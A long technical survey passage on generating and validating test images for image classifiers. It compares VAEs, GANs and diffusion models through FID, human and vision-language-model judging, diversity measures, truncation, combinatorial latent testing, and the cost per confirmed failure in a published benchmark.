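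In the two-value example, the value itself can serve as the only feature. The real data have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A generator that always outputs +1 has mean 1 and standard deviation 0, so its distance is 1 + 1 = 2. One that always outputs 0 gets a better score, 0 + 1 = 1, although all its images are invalid. A generator that outputs standard normal noise gets a perfect 0 and almost never produces a valid value. Real Inception features contain much more information, but FID still compares only their averages and spreads. It doesn't score individual images or measure whether they show the class a tester asked for.

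Its usual form also needs far more images than most test studies produce. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) used 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images for each score. It compared the scores of 41 generators on four datasets with the judgement of more than 1,000 paid participants, who saw one image at a time and said whether it was real or generated. A generator's images counted as more realistic the more often participants mistook them for real ones.

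People judged diffusion images the most realistic on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a set of bedroom photographs. On faces, diffusion models and GANs tied. Yet FID often gave GANs the better score, and outside CIFAR-10 it had no strong correlation with human judgement. Stein and colleagues call this unfair to diffusion models and attribute it mainly to the Inception network, which FID uses to extract image features. Most of the discrepancy disappeared when they used features from DINOv2 instead. They also tested whether diffusion models scored worse because their images were less varied, and found that this did not explain the discrepancy.

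The human ranking of the 41 generators is unusually good evidence about the model families because each generator learned only from images in its own dataset. Pretraining on web images therefore cannot explain the advantage of diffusion models here, though it might in the benchmark that used Stable Diffusion. However, people judged ordinary samples rather than images found by searching for classifier failures.

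Weissl and colleagues reached a more favourable view of FID. They ran HyNeA on ImageNet with nine learning-rate settings and compared FID with people's realism ratings. The rank correlation was 0.82, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They conclude that FID can stand in for human ratings when a tester tunes the tool. This is compatible with the earlier finding. Raising HyNeA's learning rate increasingly damages the images, and both people's ratings and the Inception features reflect that damage. A GAN and a diffusion model differ in subtler ways, which may affect FID and human ratings differently. The correlation also rests on only 20 test images per setting. I would trust FID to compare settings of one tool, but not to choose between model families.

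### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model can answer written questions about an image, including both questions that testers ask people. *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing* (2026) describes a typical use, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o checked 78,872 generated images for the object each was supposed to show and found it missing from 16,992, more than a fifth. Nobody had altered these images to fool a classifier, so a prompt is a doubtful label even before testers start searching for images that fool one.

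*EquiSteer* (2026) compares GPT-4o with two human labellers on 600 generated images of people. On questions with two possible answers, such as whether someone wore glasses, GPT-4o agreed with each labeller at least 97.8% of the time. On perceived race, which had five categories, it agreed with one labeller about 95% of the time and with the other 83% to 86%. The labellers agreed with each other only 79% to 80% of the time. GPT-4o therefore matched each labeller about as well as the other labeller did. These were ordinary generated portraits, though, and images near a decision boundary may be much harder to label.

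A model's label is sometimes better than the human one, so models can help identify images whose labels should be rechecked. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), annotators reviewed difficult ImageNet images with several proposed labels, including GPT-4o's. The labels were in random order, and their sources were hidden. For about half of the images, the annotators accepted GPT-4o's label as the only correct one or added it to the existing label.

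*Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues, 2026) used a jury of three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to judge whether fog, rain, snow or darkness added to a driving scene looked convincing and left the rest of the scene intact. The jury also judged real bad-weather photographs and rejected some of them, so the acceptance rate for real photographs is a useful ceiling for the generated images. But each judge gave a single yes or no for both questions together, so the acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether images were rejected for unrealistic rain or for a missing car. Ruck and colleagues have not yet compared the jury with people on these images. They cite correlations of 0.72 to 0.94 from a study of general image editing, but warn that these may not apply to their images.

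Two of the four image-editing models tested came from OpenAI and Google, which also made two of the judges. Models from the same company may have been trained on some of the same images, so a judge could miss the generator's typical mistakes. Failure tests carry a further risk because the search selects images that one vision network misclassifies, and the judge contains another vision network. An image that both misclassify would be recorded as having a changed label or, worse, as a clean result.

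Even if the judge's errors are independent, many of the failures it accepts can be false when few of the recorded failures are genuine. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 recorded failures have kept their label, roughly the rate among SINVAD's valid SVHN images, and that the judge is right 95% of the time. It will accept 95 of those 100 and 45 of the other 900, so almost a third of the accepted images will have lost their label. People should therefore check the accepted images, or at least a random sample large enough to estimate that fraction.

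### When people disagree too

Some images have no single correct label. *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella, 2022) defines an image as truly ambiguous if more than one class has a non-zero probability of being correct. This depends only on the task, whereas a decision boundary depends on the classifier. An image on the boundary may be truly ambiguous, but it may also be a clear 4 or a meaningless scribble.

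A well-trained classifier should have its boundary among the ambiguous images, such as shapes halfway between a 4 and a 9. If the boundary lies elsewhere, the classifier mislabels the images between it and the ambiguous region even though they are clear to people, and these are the failures a tester wants to find. In ordinary data, a classifier's uncertainty is a poor guide to ambiguity. Weiss and colleagues examined the 300 MNIST test images on which a classifier was least certain and considered only 18 of them possibly ambiguous. A search for the boundary in a generator's latent space may produce many more ambiguous images.

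Suppose the seed is a 4 and the classifier labels five of the resulting images "9". Three people judge each image. The tester counts an image as valid if at least two of them see a digit, and assigns it a class if at least two name the same digit.

| Image | Answers | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 4 | Confirmed failure |
| B | 4, 4, 9 | Confirmed failure, by majority |
| C | 4, 9, 9 | Label changed, so the classifier agrees with most people |
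| D | 4, 9, no digit | Valid but ambiguous |
| E | 9, no digit, no digit | Invalid |

Image B is harder to judge because one person in three gave the classifier's answer. If the whole population were evenly split between 4 and 9, a majority of three raters would still choose 4 half of the time. All three would choose 4 one time in eight, and with only two raters, both would choose it one time in four. Requiring all three to agree therefore removes most ambiguous images, but it also rejects some clear ones. If each rater reads a clear 4 correctly 95% of the time, a majority will be right in 99% of cases, but all three will be right in only 86%. A sensible compromise is to accept A at once and show B to more people.

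The wording of the question also matters. HyNeA's raters answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" about one named class. Someone who sees D as equally a 4 and a 9 could say "yes" when asked about either class. A list of classes reveals the conflict, provided it also offers "unsure" and "none of these" so that raters don't have to guess.

The classifier's answer for image D is not an error, but its scores may still be worth checking. Scores of 0.48 for "9" and 0.46 for "4" describe the image well, while 0.99 for "9" is overconfident. A tester can keep such images to check whether a system recognises doubtful inputs and passes them to a person. Weiss and colleagues generated ambiguous digits and clothes for this purpose and tried 16 methods of flagging doubtful inputs. The methods best at detecting ambiguity were worse at detecting invalid images, and vice versa, so a system that may receive both could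 need more than one method.

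## Measuring and increasing the diversity of tests

Fifty confirmed failures of a classifier can come from fifty different faults or all from the same one. Researchers use "diversity" for three quantities: how different the test images look, how much of the variety in real data the generator can produce, and how many different errors the tests reveal. A test set can score well on one of these and badly on another.

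### Different images, one error

Test images that look very different can reveal fewer distinct errors than images that look almost the same. For example, the classifier that tells castles from palaces by whether the sky is cloudy might label 20 generated castles of many shapes and sizes "palace" because they are all under clear skies. Those images reveal only one error, whereas 20 nearly identical 4s reveal four if a digit classifier labels them as 9, 7, 6 or 1.

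Visual measures of a test set's diversity don't depend on the classifier's answers. The most common one is the average LPIPS distance, a learned measure of how different two images look, over all pairs of images. A set of 20 images has 190 pairs. Other measures, such as the one used to evaluate HyNeA, take the variance of features that a neural network extracts from the images.

To measure the diversity of errors, Duan and colleagues count the different wrong classes that a tool reaches from each seed. When they test two classifiers against each other, they count the different pairs of conflicting answers. Ten classes allow 45 such pairs. A tool that finds more failures will tend to find more pairs by chance, so they also repeat the count on equal-sized random samples of each tool's failures. LATTE scored highest on all these measures.

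Weißl and colleagues measure how evenly a tool's tests are spread over the possible wrong classes, but they warn that adding noise to images can also produce a wide spread. They say the digit 7 has plausible boundaries with 1 and 5, but probably none with 8. Testers should therefore count errors only among confirmed failures. Even then, several faults can lead a classifier to confuse the same two classes. For example, it might classify some castles as palaces because of the sky and others because of a flag on the roof.

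### How much of the real variety a generator covers

Recall estimates the share of real images that lie within the generator's range. *Scalable Single-Cell Gene Expression Generation with Latent Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the usual formulas, which work for any kind of data. A program first turns each image into a list of features. It then draws a ball around each generated image, just large enough to reach the k-th nearest generated image. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside at least one ball. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one ball drawn the same way around real images. A generator with mode collapse typically has high precision and low recall.

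A single outlying generated image can inflate recall. Suppose k is 1, ten real images lie on a line at the integers from 0 to 9, and the generated images lie at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 8.9. The image at 8.9 is 8.7 from its nearest generated neighbour, so its ball contains every real image from 1 to 9. The real image at 0 coincides with a generated one, so recall is 100%, although the generator produced nothing between 0.2 and 8.9.

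Coverage is a similar measure that uses balls around the real images instead. It is the share of real images that have at least one generated image within their ball. In the example, each ball has a radius of 1, and only the real images at 0, 1, 8 and 9 have a generated image within theirs, so coverage is 40%.

But coverage requires only one nearby image, however rarely the generator produces it. In the two-value example, a generator that outputs +1 in 999 of 1,000 draws and −1 in the other would cover both values. *CADMA* (2026) argues that existing measures can overestimate recall because they depend only on where the generated images lie, and it proposes a measure that also depends on whether they occur in the right proportions. The proportions matter to a tester who can use only 100 seeds, because an image that appears once in 1,000 draws will probably not be among them.

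*Generative Modeling via Drifting* (2026) lists precision and recall for several generators on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels, including its own one-step model:

| Generator | Kind | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN-deep | GAN | 0.87 | 0.28 |
| StyleGAN-XL | GAN | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| DiT-XL/2 | Multi-step diffusion | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| SiT-XL/2 | Multi-step flow | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| Drifting Model, latent L/2 | One-step | 0.79 | 0.62 |

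BigGAN-deep has the highest precision and by far the lowest recall, the pattern expected of mode collapse. The gap between StyleGAN-XL and the multi-step models is much smaller. The multi-step models used guidance, so a lower guidance scale might raise their recall.

The ranking of the newer generators depends on the measure. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) reports that, on ImageNet, the diffusion model ADM has higher recall than StyleGAN-XL (0.79 versus 0.74) but lower coverage (0.89 versus 0.96). BigGAN trails them on both measures, with a recall of 0.44 and a coverage of 0.57. Values from different studies are not comparable, since another study reports a recall of 0.53 for StyleGAN-XL.

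Huang and colleagues found a similar narrowing at lower resolution. On 64-pixel ImageNet images, their R3GAN reached a recall of 0.59, compared with 0.48 for BigGAN-deep and about 0.63 for many diffusion models. On 256-pixel faces, R3GAN reached 0.49 and StyleGAN2, the generator used in much of the Mimicry work, reached 0.43.

None of these comparisons includes an ordinary VAE. *Generating Diverse and Rare Inputs for Neural Networks* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024) measured coverage for VAEs on smaller datasets and found that it depends heavily on training. A basic VAE covered 14.5% of the MNIST test images. A version that estimates the best variance v for the decoder's output, instead of fixing it in advance, covered 75.6%. On SVHN the same change raised coverage from 45% to 74%. This fits the earlier finding that too large a v can cause posterior collapse.

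### Variety lost during the search

All these figures describe random draws from a generator, but a search may use only a small part of what the generator can produce. Most VAE tools start from encoded test images and stay fairly close to them, so their tests inherit the gaps in the test set. VAEs do not require this approach. A GAN search cannot reach kinds of image that the generator has dropped. With a diffusion model, strong guidance favours typical examples of the class in the prompt.

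In the benchmark that covers VAEs, GANs and diffusion models, each search returns at most one image per seed, so the number of usable seeds also limits the number of test images.

Maryam and colleagues did not measure diversity in that benchmark and list it as future work, so it is unknown whether the model family with the most confirmed failures also revealed the widest variety of errors. This is especially uncertain for ImageNet because each set of searches covered a single class. Dozens of misclassified pizza images, for example, might all have received the same wrong label.

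The experimental data are public, so other researchers could count the wrong classes among the confirmed failures, using equal-sized samples from each family. On CIFAR-10, however, the VAE and the GAN each produced only four or five confirmed failures at either step size, which is too few to say much about diversity.

### Truncation: less variety, more usable images

A tester can deliberately give up some variety to get more usable images. In a StyleGAN, truncation does this by pulling each intermediate latent vector w towards the average vector w̄:

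w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

The factor ψ scales the difference between each seed's latent vector w and the average vector. If one entry of w is 1.2 and its average is 0.2, then ψ = 0.6 moves it to 0.2 + 0.6 × 1.0 = 0.8. Setting ψ = 1 changes nothing, and ψ = 0 gives every seed the same latent vector. The average cancels out when one vector is subtracted from another, so the distance between any two seeds' vectors is multiplied by ψ. Vectors near the average tend to produce more realistic images because the generator was trained on many similar vectors.

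Merabishvili and colleagues measured the effect on tests made with StyleGAN2. Their main method, style mixing, starts with a truncated image of one class and blends in a rival class at chosen layers. A binary search finds the smallest amount of blending that changes the classifier's prediction. They collected 25 such images for each setting, and two people judged whether each was still a valid example of its original class, which would confirm that the classifier had failed.

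They also tried an adaptive schedule, which starts every seed at ψ = 1 and lowers ψ in steps, but not below 0.5, until the image passes an automatic check. A simpler method, first-flip, does no blending and just lowers ψ until the classifier's prediction changes. The table gives the number of accepted images out of 25 and their average LPIPS distance.

| Setting | MNIST: accepted | LPIPS | FashionMNIST: accepted | LPIPS | CIFAR-10: accepted | LPIPS |
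|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 11 | 0.194 | 23 | 0.240 | 13 | 0.424 |
| ψ = 0.9 | 12 | 0.224 | 24 | 0.236 | 13 | 0.404 |
| ψ = 0.8 | 16 | 0.215 | 25 | 0.173 | 16 | 0.400 |
| ψ = 0.7 | 14 | 0.190 | 25 | 0.203 | 15 | 0.406 |
| ψ = 0.6 | 20 | 0.152 | 24 | 0.166 | 17 | 0.383 |
| ψ = 0.5 | 17 | 0.143 | 25 | 0.170 | 16 | 0.338 |
| Adaptive | 15 | 0.252 | 22 | 0.214 | 13 | 0.421 |
| First-flip | 19 | 0.156 | 25 | 0.227 | 16 | 0.386 |

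On MNIST, truncation at ψ = 0.6 raised the share of accepted images from 44% to 80% and reduced the average visual distance by 22%. On FashionMNIST, people accepted almost all images even without truncation, so the same setting added only one accepted image, while the average visual distance fell by 31%. On CIFAR-10, it added four accepted images and reduced the distance by 10%.

With only 25 images per setting, these differences are uncertain. By Fisher's exact test, a gap as large as 11 versus 20 accepted images would occur by chance about 2% of the time. But ψ = 0.6 was the best of the fixed settings on MNIST, and picking the best one from the results exaggerates the gain. The gap of four images on CIFAR-10 could easily be chance. The LPIPS averages may be even less reliable, because the study defines them over accepted images of the same class. If 11 accepted digits are spread over ten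 classes, there are very few pairs to compare.

The adaptive schedule mainly reduced the number of seeds needed per accepted image. On MNIST it needed about 11, compared with 23 at ψ = 0.6 and 46 without truncation, and 12 of its 15 accepted images came from seeds that would otherwise have been discarded. It also had the highest LPIPS distance on MNIST, perhaps because it truncates each seed only as much as necessary. On FashionMNIST it needed 8 seeds, against 19 without truncation, but first-flip needed fewer than 4. On CIFAR-10 the adaptive schedule made almost no difference (20 against 21), and a fixed ψ of 0.5 needed the fewest, about 7.

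I would treat ψ = 0.6 only as a starting point for a tester's own trial. The study also doesn't report how many different errors the accepted images reveal, so we don't know how many faults testers would miss because of truncation. Merabishvili and colleagues suggest calibrating a diffusion model's guidance scale in the same way but have not tried it.

### CIT4DNN: covering combinations of latent values

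CIT4DNN, a tool by Dola and colleagues, is designed to produce diverse tests directly. It applies combinatorial testing, a method from ordinary software testing, where a fault may appear only when two or three settings have particular values together. The tool treats each number in a VAE's latent vector as a setting, divides its possible values into ranges, and generates tests that cover every combination of ranges for every set of t numbers.

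Suppose that a latent vector has three numbers and that each can be low (L) or high (H). There are eight complete combinations, but four tests are enough to cover every pair:

| Test | First number | Second number | Third number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | L | L | L |
| B | L | H | H |
| C | H | L | H |
| D | H | H | L |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of low and high values (LL, LH, HL and HH), so 2-way coverage (t = 2) is complete. If the first number controls stroke thickness and the second controls slant, the tests include a thick slanted digit, which a random sample could miss.

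The reduction in tests is far larger in practice. The MNIST VAE has nine latent numbers, each divided into 20 ranges that a random draw is equally likely to fall into, which gives 512 billion possible combinations. With t = 3, there are 84 ways to choose three numbers and 8,000 combinations of ranges for each choice, or 672,000 in total. Each test covers 84 of these, and the tool covered them all with about 14,700 tests. For each test, the tool then picks a value within each range and decodes the resulting vector into an image.

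The tool can also restrict its tests to rare latent vectors, which are unusually long or short. One example uses vectors of two numbers with a length between 2.898 and 3.255, and splits the space into boxes by dividing each number's range at −0.67, 0 and 0.67. The tool rules out the four central boxes because all their vectors are too short. A random point in another box may still be too short. For instance, (−0.2, 1.0) has a length of 1.02. The tool therefore solves for a valid point in the same box, such as (−0.2, 3.0), which has a length of 3.01.

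Random sampling is a very inefficient way to cover combinations of latent values. In the rarest region tested on MNIST, CIT4DNN reached full coverage with 16,100 tests in 74 seconds, while random sampling drew 1.5 billion vectors in an hour and covered only 88% of the combinations. In the common region, which contains 99% of random vectors, random sampling also reached full coverage but needed about seven times as many tests as CIT4DNN.

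The combinations correspond at least partly to differences that people can name. The researchers compared CIT4DNN with DeepHyperion-CS, a tool that deliberately varies a digit's brightness, orientation and number of pen strokes. They made a grid from these features and counted the cells each test set filled. Using common and rare vectors together, CIT4DNN filled more cells in under two minutes than DeepHyperion-CS did in an hour. Raising t from 1 to 3 improved diversity more than using finer ranges did.

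Rare vectors also produced more errors by the study's definition, which counts any image on which two classifiers disagree:

| Dataset | Disagreements in the common region | In the rarest region |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5.2% of tests | 19.6% |
| FashionMNIST | 24.4% | 27.0% |
| SVHN | 18.6% | 24.6% |

No one judged these images for validity, and the realism checks used only the common region. Some of the additional disagreements may therefore come from ambiguous or meaningless images. Dola and colleagues expect that vectors too far from the usual range will stop producing images like the training data. A vector that is rare for the VAE may also not correspond to a rare situation in the world.

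*Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (2025) objects that CIT4DNN does not look for a classifier's weaknesses and may miss them by concentrating on rare inputs. The results partly support this. In the common region of MNIST, SINVAD found 842 disagreements and CIT4DNN found 671. But SINVAD ran for five hours, and CIT4DNN found 1,339 in 50 seconds when the researchers let it make a second set of tests. It does this by swapping columns in the table of combinations, which preserves the coverage and gives new images.

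Tests that cover a VAE's whole latent space can still miss many real images. CIT4DNN's VAE for MNIST covered 75% of the real test images, and its VAE for FashionMNIST covered only 57%. Testers can also measure the coverage of tests they already have. *Input Distribution Coverage*, an earlier paper by Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, used a VAE's encoder to find which combinations of latent values an existing test set contains. That set could come from a GAN or a diffusion model.

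This way of generating tests works best with short latent vectors. The number of tests rose from about 14,700 for nine latent numbers to 29,700 for 30. There are more than 700 billion ways to choose three of the 16,384 numbers in Stable Diffusion's starting noise. With a diffusion model, it makes more sense to combine features named in the prompt, such as object, background and weather, and to cover every pair of them.

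## Choosing a generator by confirmed failures and cost

Confirming a failure takes computing time to generate the image and people's time to judge it. The best evidence on both comes from the benchmark that Maryam and colleagues presented in 2025 at ICST, a software testing conference. They ran VAEs, GANs and diffusion models through the same genetic algorithm and had people check every failure it recorded.

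### Five tasks and 364 assessors

The tasks were to classify MNIST digits, SVHN house numbers, CIFAR-10 photographs, ImageNet teddy bears and ImageNet pizzas. Each task had one VAE, one GAN and one diffusion model. The researchers kept the usable seeds from each generator's 100 and ran two searches from each, one with a small initial step and one with an initial step ten times larger.

The searches recorded 1,819 failures. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, judged them in 182 surveys of about ten images each. Two people answered each survey, for a total of 364 assessors. The researchers admitted only workers with approval ratings above 95% and ignored responses from anyone who failed an attention check.

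For the digits and CIFAR-10, assessors chose one of the ten classes or an option for images outside the domain. For ImageNet, they chose between the intended class, the classifier's eight most common answers for that task, "another real-world object" and "no real-world objects". An image counted as valid if both assessors placed it inside the domain. High validity is easier to reach on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10 because any real object is inside the ImageNet domain. For example, a pizza image that has changed into an unnamed dessert is still valid.

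### Results at the larger step

| Task | Generator | Usable seeds | Recorded failures | Valid | Confirmed failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | VAE | 99 | 99 | 73 | 36 |
| | GAN | 99 | 96 | 67 | 42 |
| | Diffusion | 87 | 87 | 35 | 12 |
| SVHN | VAE | 66 | 66 | 26 | 8 |
| | GAN | 84 | 83 | 30 | 15 |
| | Diffusion | 95 | 95 | 22 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | VAE | 39 | 39 | 12 | 4 |
| | GAN | 69 | 69 | 22 | 5 |
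| | Diffusion | 87 | 87 | 54 | 37 |
| Teddy bear | VAE | 14 | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| | GAN | 85 | 85 | 71 | 23 |
| | Diffusion | 87 | 87 | 82 | 46 |
| Pizza | VAE | 25 | 25 | 20 | 15 |
| | GAN | 99 | 99 | 86 | 44 |
| | Diffusion | 73 | 73 | 73 | 63 |

The GAN produced the most confirmed failures on the two digit datasets, and diffusion produced the most on the three photographic tasks. The GAN's lead over the VAE (42 to 36 on MNIST and 15 to 8 on SVHN) could easily be due to chance, but diffusion's lead on CIFAR-10 is unlikely to be.

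Almost every search at this step size ended in a recorded failure, so the generator families differ in how many photographs are excluded before the search and how many failures people reject after it. Most photographs are excluded for the VAE because the classifier no longer recognises them once the VAE has rebuilt them. People confirmed the failures for more than half of the few teddy bear and pizza images that remained.

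The GAN has plenty of usable seeds, but many of its images change class during the search. People accepted 71 of its 85 teddy bear failures as real objects but saw a teddy bear in only 23. On CIFAR-10, they accepted only 22 of its 69 failures as valid, and only 5 of those kept their label.

Diffusion models do poorly on digits. On SVHN, the diffusion model had more usable seeds than the VAE or the GAN and changed the classifier's answer every time, but people accepted only 22 of its 95 images as house numbers and saw the intended digit in 4. People rejected a far smaller share of its images on photographs, and all 73 of the pizza images that the classifier got wrong were valid.

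### The smaller step reverses the SVHN result

| Task | Recorded failures: VAE | GAN | Diffusion | Confirmed failures: VAE | GAN | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 | 8 | 44 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| SVHN | 33 | 36 | 66 | 7 | 5 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 | 46 | 78 | 5 | 4 | 29 |
| Teddy bear | 14 | 85 | 86 | 9 | 23 | 39 |
| Pizza | 25 | 87 | 71 | 21 | 36 | 65 |

With the smaller step, most VAE and GAN searches on MNIST ran all 250 rounds without changing the classifier's prediction. On SVHN, diffusion went from last to first, with 15 confirmed failures against 7 for the VAE and 5 for the GAN.

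Maryam and colleagues conclude that larger steps speed up the search without clear evidence of harm to validity or labels across all the models. That is a fair summary of the whole set, but diffusion on SVHN is an exception. Among its valid images, 15 of 26 kept their label at the smaller step and only 4 of 22 at the larger one. By Fisher's exact test, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The larger step raised recorded failures from 66 to 95, so a tester who counted only those would have chosen it and lost most of the confirmed failures.

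### Errors in the published comparisons

According to the preprint's text, diffusion preserved up to 32 times more labels than the GAN on CIFAR-10. The counts in the results table are 37 and 5, which is a difference of 32 but a ratio of 7.4. The GAN, also according to the text, produced up to seven times more label-preserving images than the other models on the digit datasets. The largest ratio on those datasets is 3.75 (15 to 4), and the 7 matches the difference between the GAN and the VAE on SVHN.

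*GIFTbench* also misstates the difference in speed. Maryam and colleagues say in the paper and their conference slides that diffusion is up to 10 times slower than the alternatives, but the generation times printed in the paper imply that it is at least 94 times slower, and more than 3,500 times slower than the VAE on MNIST.

*GIFTbench* does not extend the benchmark. Its demonstration uses ten pizza seeds per generator at the smaller step. The GAN had the highest failure rate there, at nine out of ten, but the lowest in the full benchmark under the same settings. The researchers say that ten seeds are too few for a statistical conclusion. They also show four pizza images that the classifier labelled "trifle", a layered dessert, so the confirmed pizza failures may include many repeats of one error.

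### What a confirmed failure costs on CIFAR-10

The benchmark's figures allow a rough calculation of the computing time, measured in seconds of work on its RTX 3090 graphics card (GPU-seconds):

GPU time = usable seeds × average rounds × 25 images × time per image

At the larger step, diffusion took 87 × 14.18 × 25 × 1.903 seconds, or about 58,700 GPU-seconds (16.3 hours). That is 1,586 GPU-seconds for each of its 37 confirmed failures. The GAN took 69 × 25.78 × 25 × 0.00173 seconds, or 77 GPU-seconds, which is 15 GPU-seconds for each of its 5 confirmed failures.

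People have to inspect every recorded failure, including those they reject. For each confirmed failure, they inspected 87/37 = 2.35 diffusion images but 69/5 = 13.8 GAN images. Diffusion therefore saves 11.45 inspections and costs 1,571 more GPU-seconds. The two generators cost the same when one inspection costs as much as

(1,586 − 15) / (13.80 − 2.35) ≈ 137 GPU-seconds

If inspecting an image costs more than that, diffusion is cheaper overall. The inspection cost includes the pay of everyone who judges the image.

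Whether a tester first runs out of time to generate images or people to judge them matters more than the average. In the 16.3 hours that diffusion needed, the GAN could have repeated its run about 760 times. At the same rates, that would yield about 3,800 confirmed failures, but people would have to judge more than 52,000 images to find them. If people can judge only 100 images, the GAN would supply about 7 confirmed failures and diffusion about 43.

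The break-even point is uncertain because the GAN's true rate, with 5 confirmed failures out of 69, could plausibly be between about 2.4% and 16%. That range puts the break-even point between roughly 40 and 400 GPU-seconds. Two details of the program have smaller effects. Its round counter starts at zero, so the real number of rounds may be one higher than reported, which would raise the break-even point to 147 GPU-seconds. Reusing the scores of each round's surviving images would lower it to about 86.

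### From GPU-seconds to money

At p dollars per GPU-hour, 137 GPU-seconds cost about 3.8p cents. For example, if a GPU rents for $1 an hour, diffusion is cheaper whenever an inspection costs more than 3.8 cents.

Weissl and colleagues paid people about $2 for a survey with 22 test images and an attention check, or roughly 9 cents per image. Having two people assess each image would cost about 18 cents. At that rate, diffusion is cheaper than the GAN on CIFAR-10 if a GPU-hour costs less than about $4.70. At $1 per GPU-hour, a confirmed failure would cost about $0.86 with diffusion, $1.76 with the VAE and $2.49 with the GAN. These amounts exclude marketplace fees, survey preparation, and expert pay for images that need it.

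The same calculation for all five tasks, at the larger step, gives these costs per confirmed failure:

| Task | GPU-seconds: VAE | GAN | Diffusion | Images to inspect: VAE | GAN | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.2 | 4.4 | 4,661 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| SVHN | 23 | 9.6 | 9,532 | 8.3 | 5.5 | 23.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 15 | 1,586 | 9.8 | 13.8 | 2.4 |
| Teddy bear | 0.6 | 50 | 610 | 1.6 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
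| Pizza | 1.3 | 56 | 706 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 1.2 |

On MNIST, diffusion never breaks even with the GAN, because it needs about a thousand times as much computing and more inspections. Diffusion's better result with the smaller step on SVHN does not change the choice there. That run took about 105 GPU-hours to find 15 confirmed failures, whereas the GAN, at the larger step, found 15 in under three minutes, although people had to inspect 83 images for the GAN and only 66 for diffusion.

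On ImageNet, diffusion needs fewer inspections than the GAN, but the margin is smaller than on CIFAR-10. The inspection cost at which the two generators break even is therefore higher, equal to the cost of about 310 GPU-seconds for teddy bears and 600 for pizza. If an inspection costs 18 cents, diffusion is cheaper only when a GPU-hour costs less than about $2.10 for teddy bears or $1.10 for pizza.

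If a diffusion model generated images 20 times faster and people confirmed just as many of its failures, the CIFAR-10 break-even would fall from 137 to about 6 GPU-seconds. On both ImageNet tasks, diffusion would need less computing time than the GAN as well as fewer inspections, because its searches take about a quarter as many rounds. On MNIST, it would still need more of both. A tester would have to measure the confirmed failures again before relying on these figures.

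Training adds a fixed amount of time. This hardly affects the choice on CIFAR-10, where the GAN and the fine-tuned diffusion model took similar times to prepare. On ImageNet, the GAN took 15 days to train and would save that much time only after producing about 2,300 confirmed teddy bear failures, so a GAN makes sense there mainly if one has already been trained.

### The VAE's low cost on ImageNet

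The VAE was the most efficient generator on teddy bears, needing less than one GPU-second and fewer inspections than diffusion per confirmed failure. Its shortage of usable seeds seems minor, since nobody has to inspect the discarded ones. A tester would have to encode about 500 labelled teddy bear photographs with the VAE to match diffusion's 46 confirmed failures.

But these failures may have little to do with teddy bears. Even when the search started from the few reconstructions that the classifier recognised, it needed an average of only 1.4 rounds to change the classifier's answer. These blurred images were probably close to being misclassified from the start. The assessors could still see a bear, so the failures are genuine, but many may occur because the classifier handles blur badly, which a tester can find out by blurring ordinary photographs. The sample is also tiny, with 9 confirmed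 failures out of 14.

### Other explanations for diffusion's lead

The diffusion model's lead may come partly from its web pretraining and class prompt, neither of which the VAE had. Class information alone doesn't guarantee a better result, though, since the GAN also had a class label and did no better than the VAE on CIFAR-10.

The ImageNet comparison is also uneven because each fine-tuned Stable Diffusion model had to generate only one class, whereas BigGAN covers all 1,000. A model fine-tuned only on pizza may keep generating pizza even after large changes to its starting noise. This could explain part of Stable Diffusion's high label preservation, and a tester who fine-tunes one model on many classes may see lower rates. Testing a diffusion model fine-tuned on all 1,000 classes would show whether this is the case.

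Results from two classes are also weak evidence about ImageNet as a whole. Diffusion produced 46 confirmed failures for teddy bears and 63 for pizza, while the GAN produced 23 and 44, so the choice of class mattered about as much as the choice of generator. Pizza varies in its toppings and stays recognisable through many changes. A class that differs from similar classes in one small feature, such as a breed of dog, might give quite different results.

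The classifiers are old as well. The ImageNet classifier was VGG19, and weaker classifiers are easier to fool with small changes. The diffusion search also fooled the three newer classifiers that Weissl and colleagues tested, though it generally needed more images. They didn't run the VAE and GAN versions on those, so nobody knows whether the ranking of the generator families holds for newer classifiers.

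How the researchers handled disagreements also affects the totals. If one assessor saw a digit and the other saw none, they did not count the image as valid. The 73 diffusion images excluded at this stage on SVHN therefore include both clear rejects and disputed cases, in unknown proportions. With a third assessor, some of them could have been counted as valid. The paper also gives no rule for valid images that the two assessors assigned to different classes, an omission that matters most for digits halfway between two shapes.

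### Reducing the cost of generation and inspection

A tester with access to the classifier's gradients can avoid most of the trial and error. The comparison by Weissl and colleagues allows a rough estimate for ImageNet. The estimate averages over their three classifiers and assumes that labels remain correct equally often whether or not the classifier's answer changed.

| Tool | Generator and control | GPU-seconds per confirmed failure | Images to inspect |
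|---|---|---|---|
| HyNeA | Diffusion, gradients | 110 | 1.3 |
| GIFTbench | Diffusion, random changes | 440 | 2.2 |
| Mimicry | StyleGAN, blending | 440 | 3.5 |

The estimate for GIFTbench is based on people's verdicts on four images, but it is of the same order as the 610 and 706 GPU-seconds from the original benchmark. HyNeA also had a newer generator, but both of its costs are lower, and no change of step size in the benchmark lowered both consistently.

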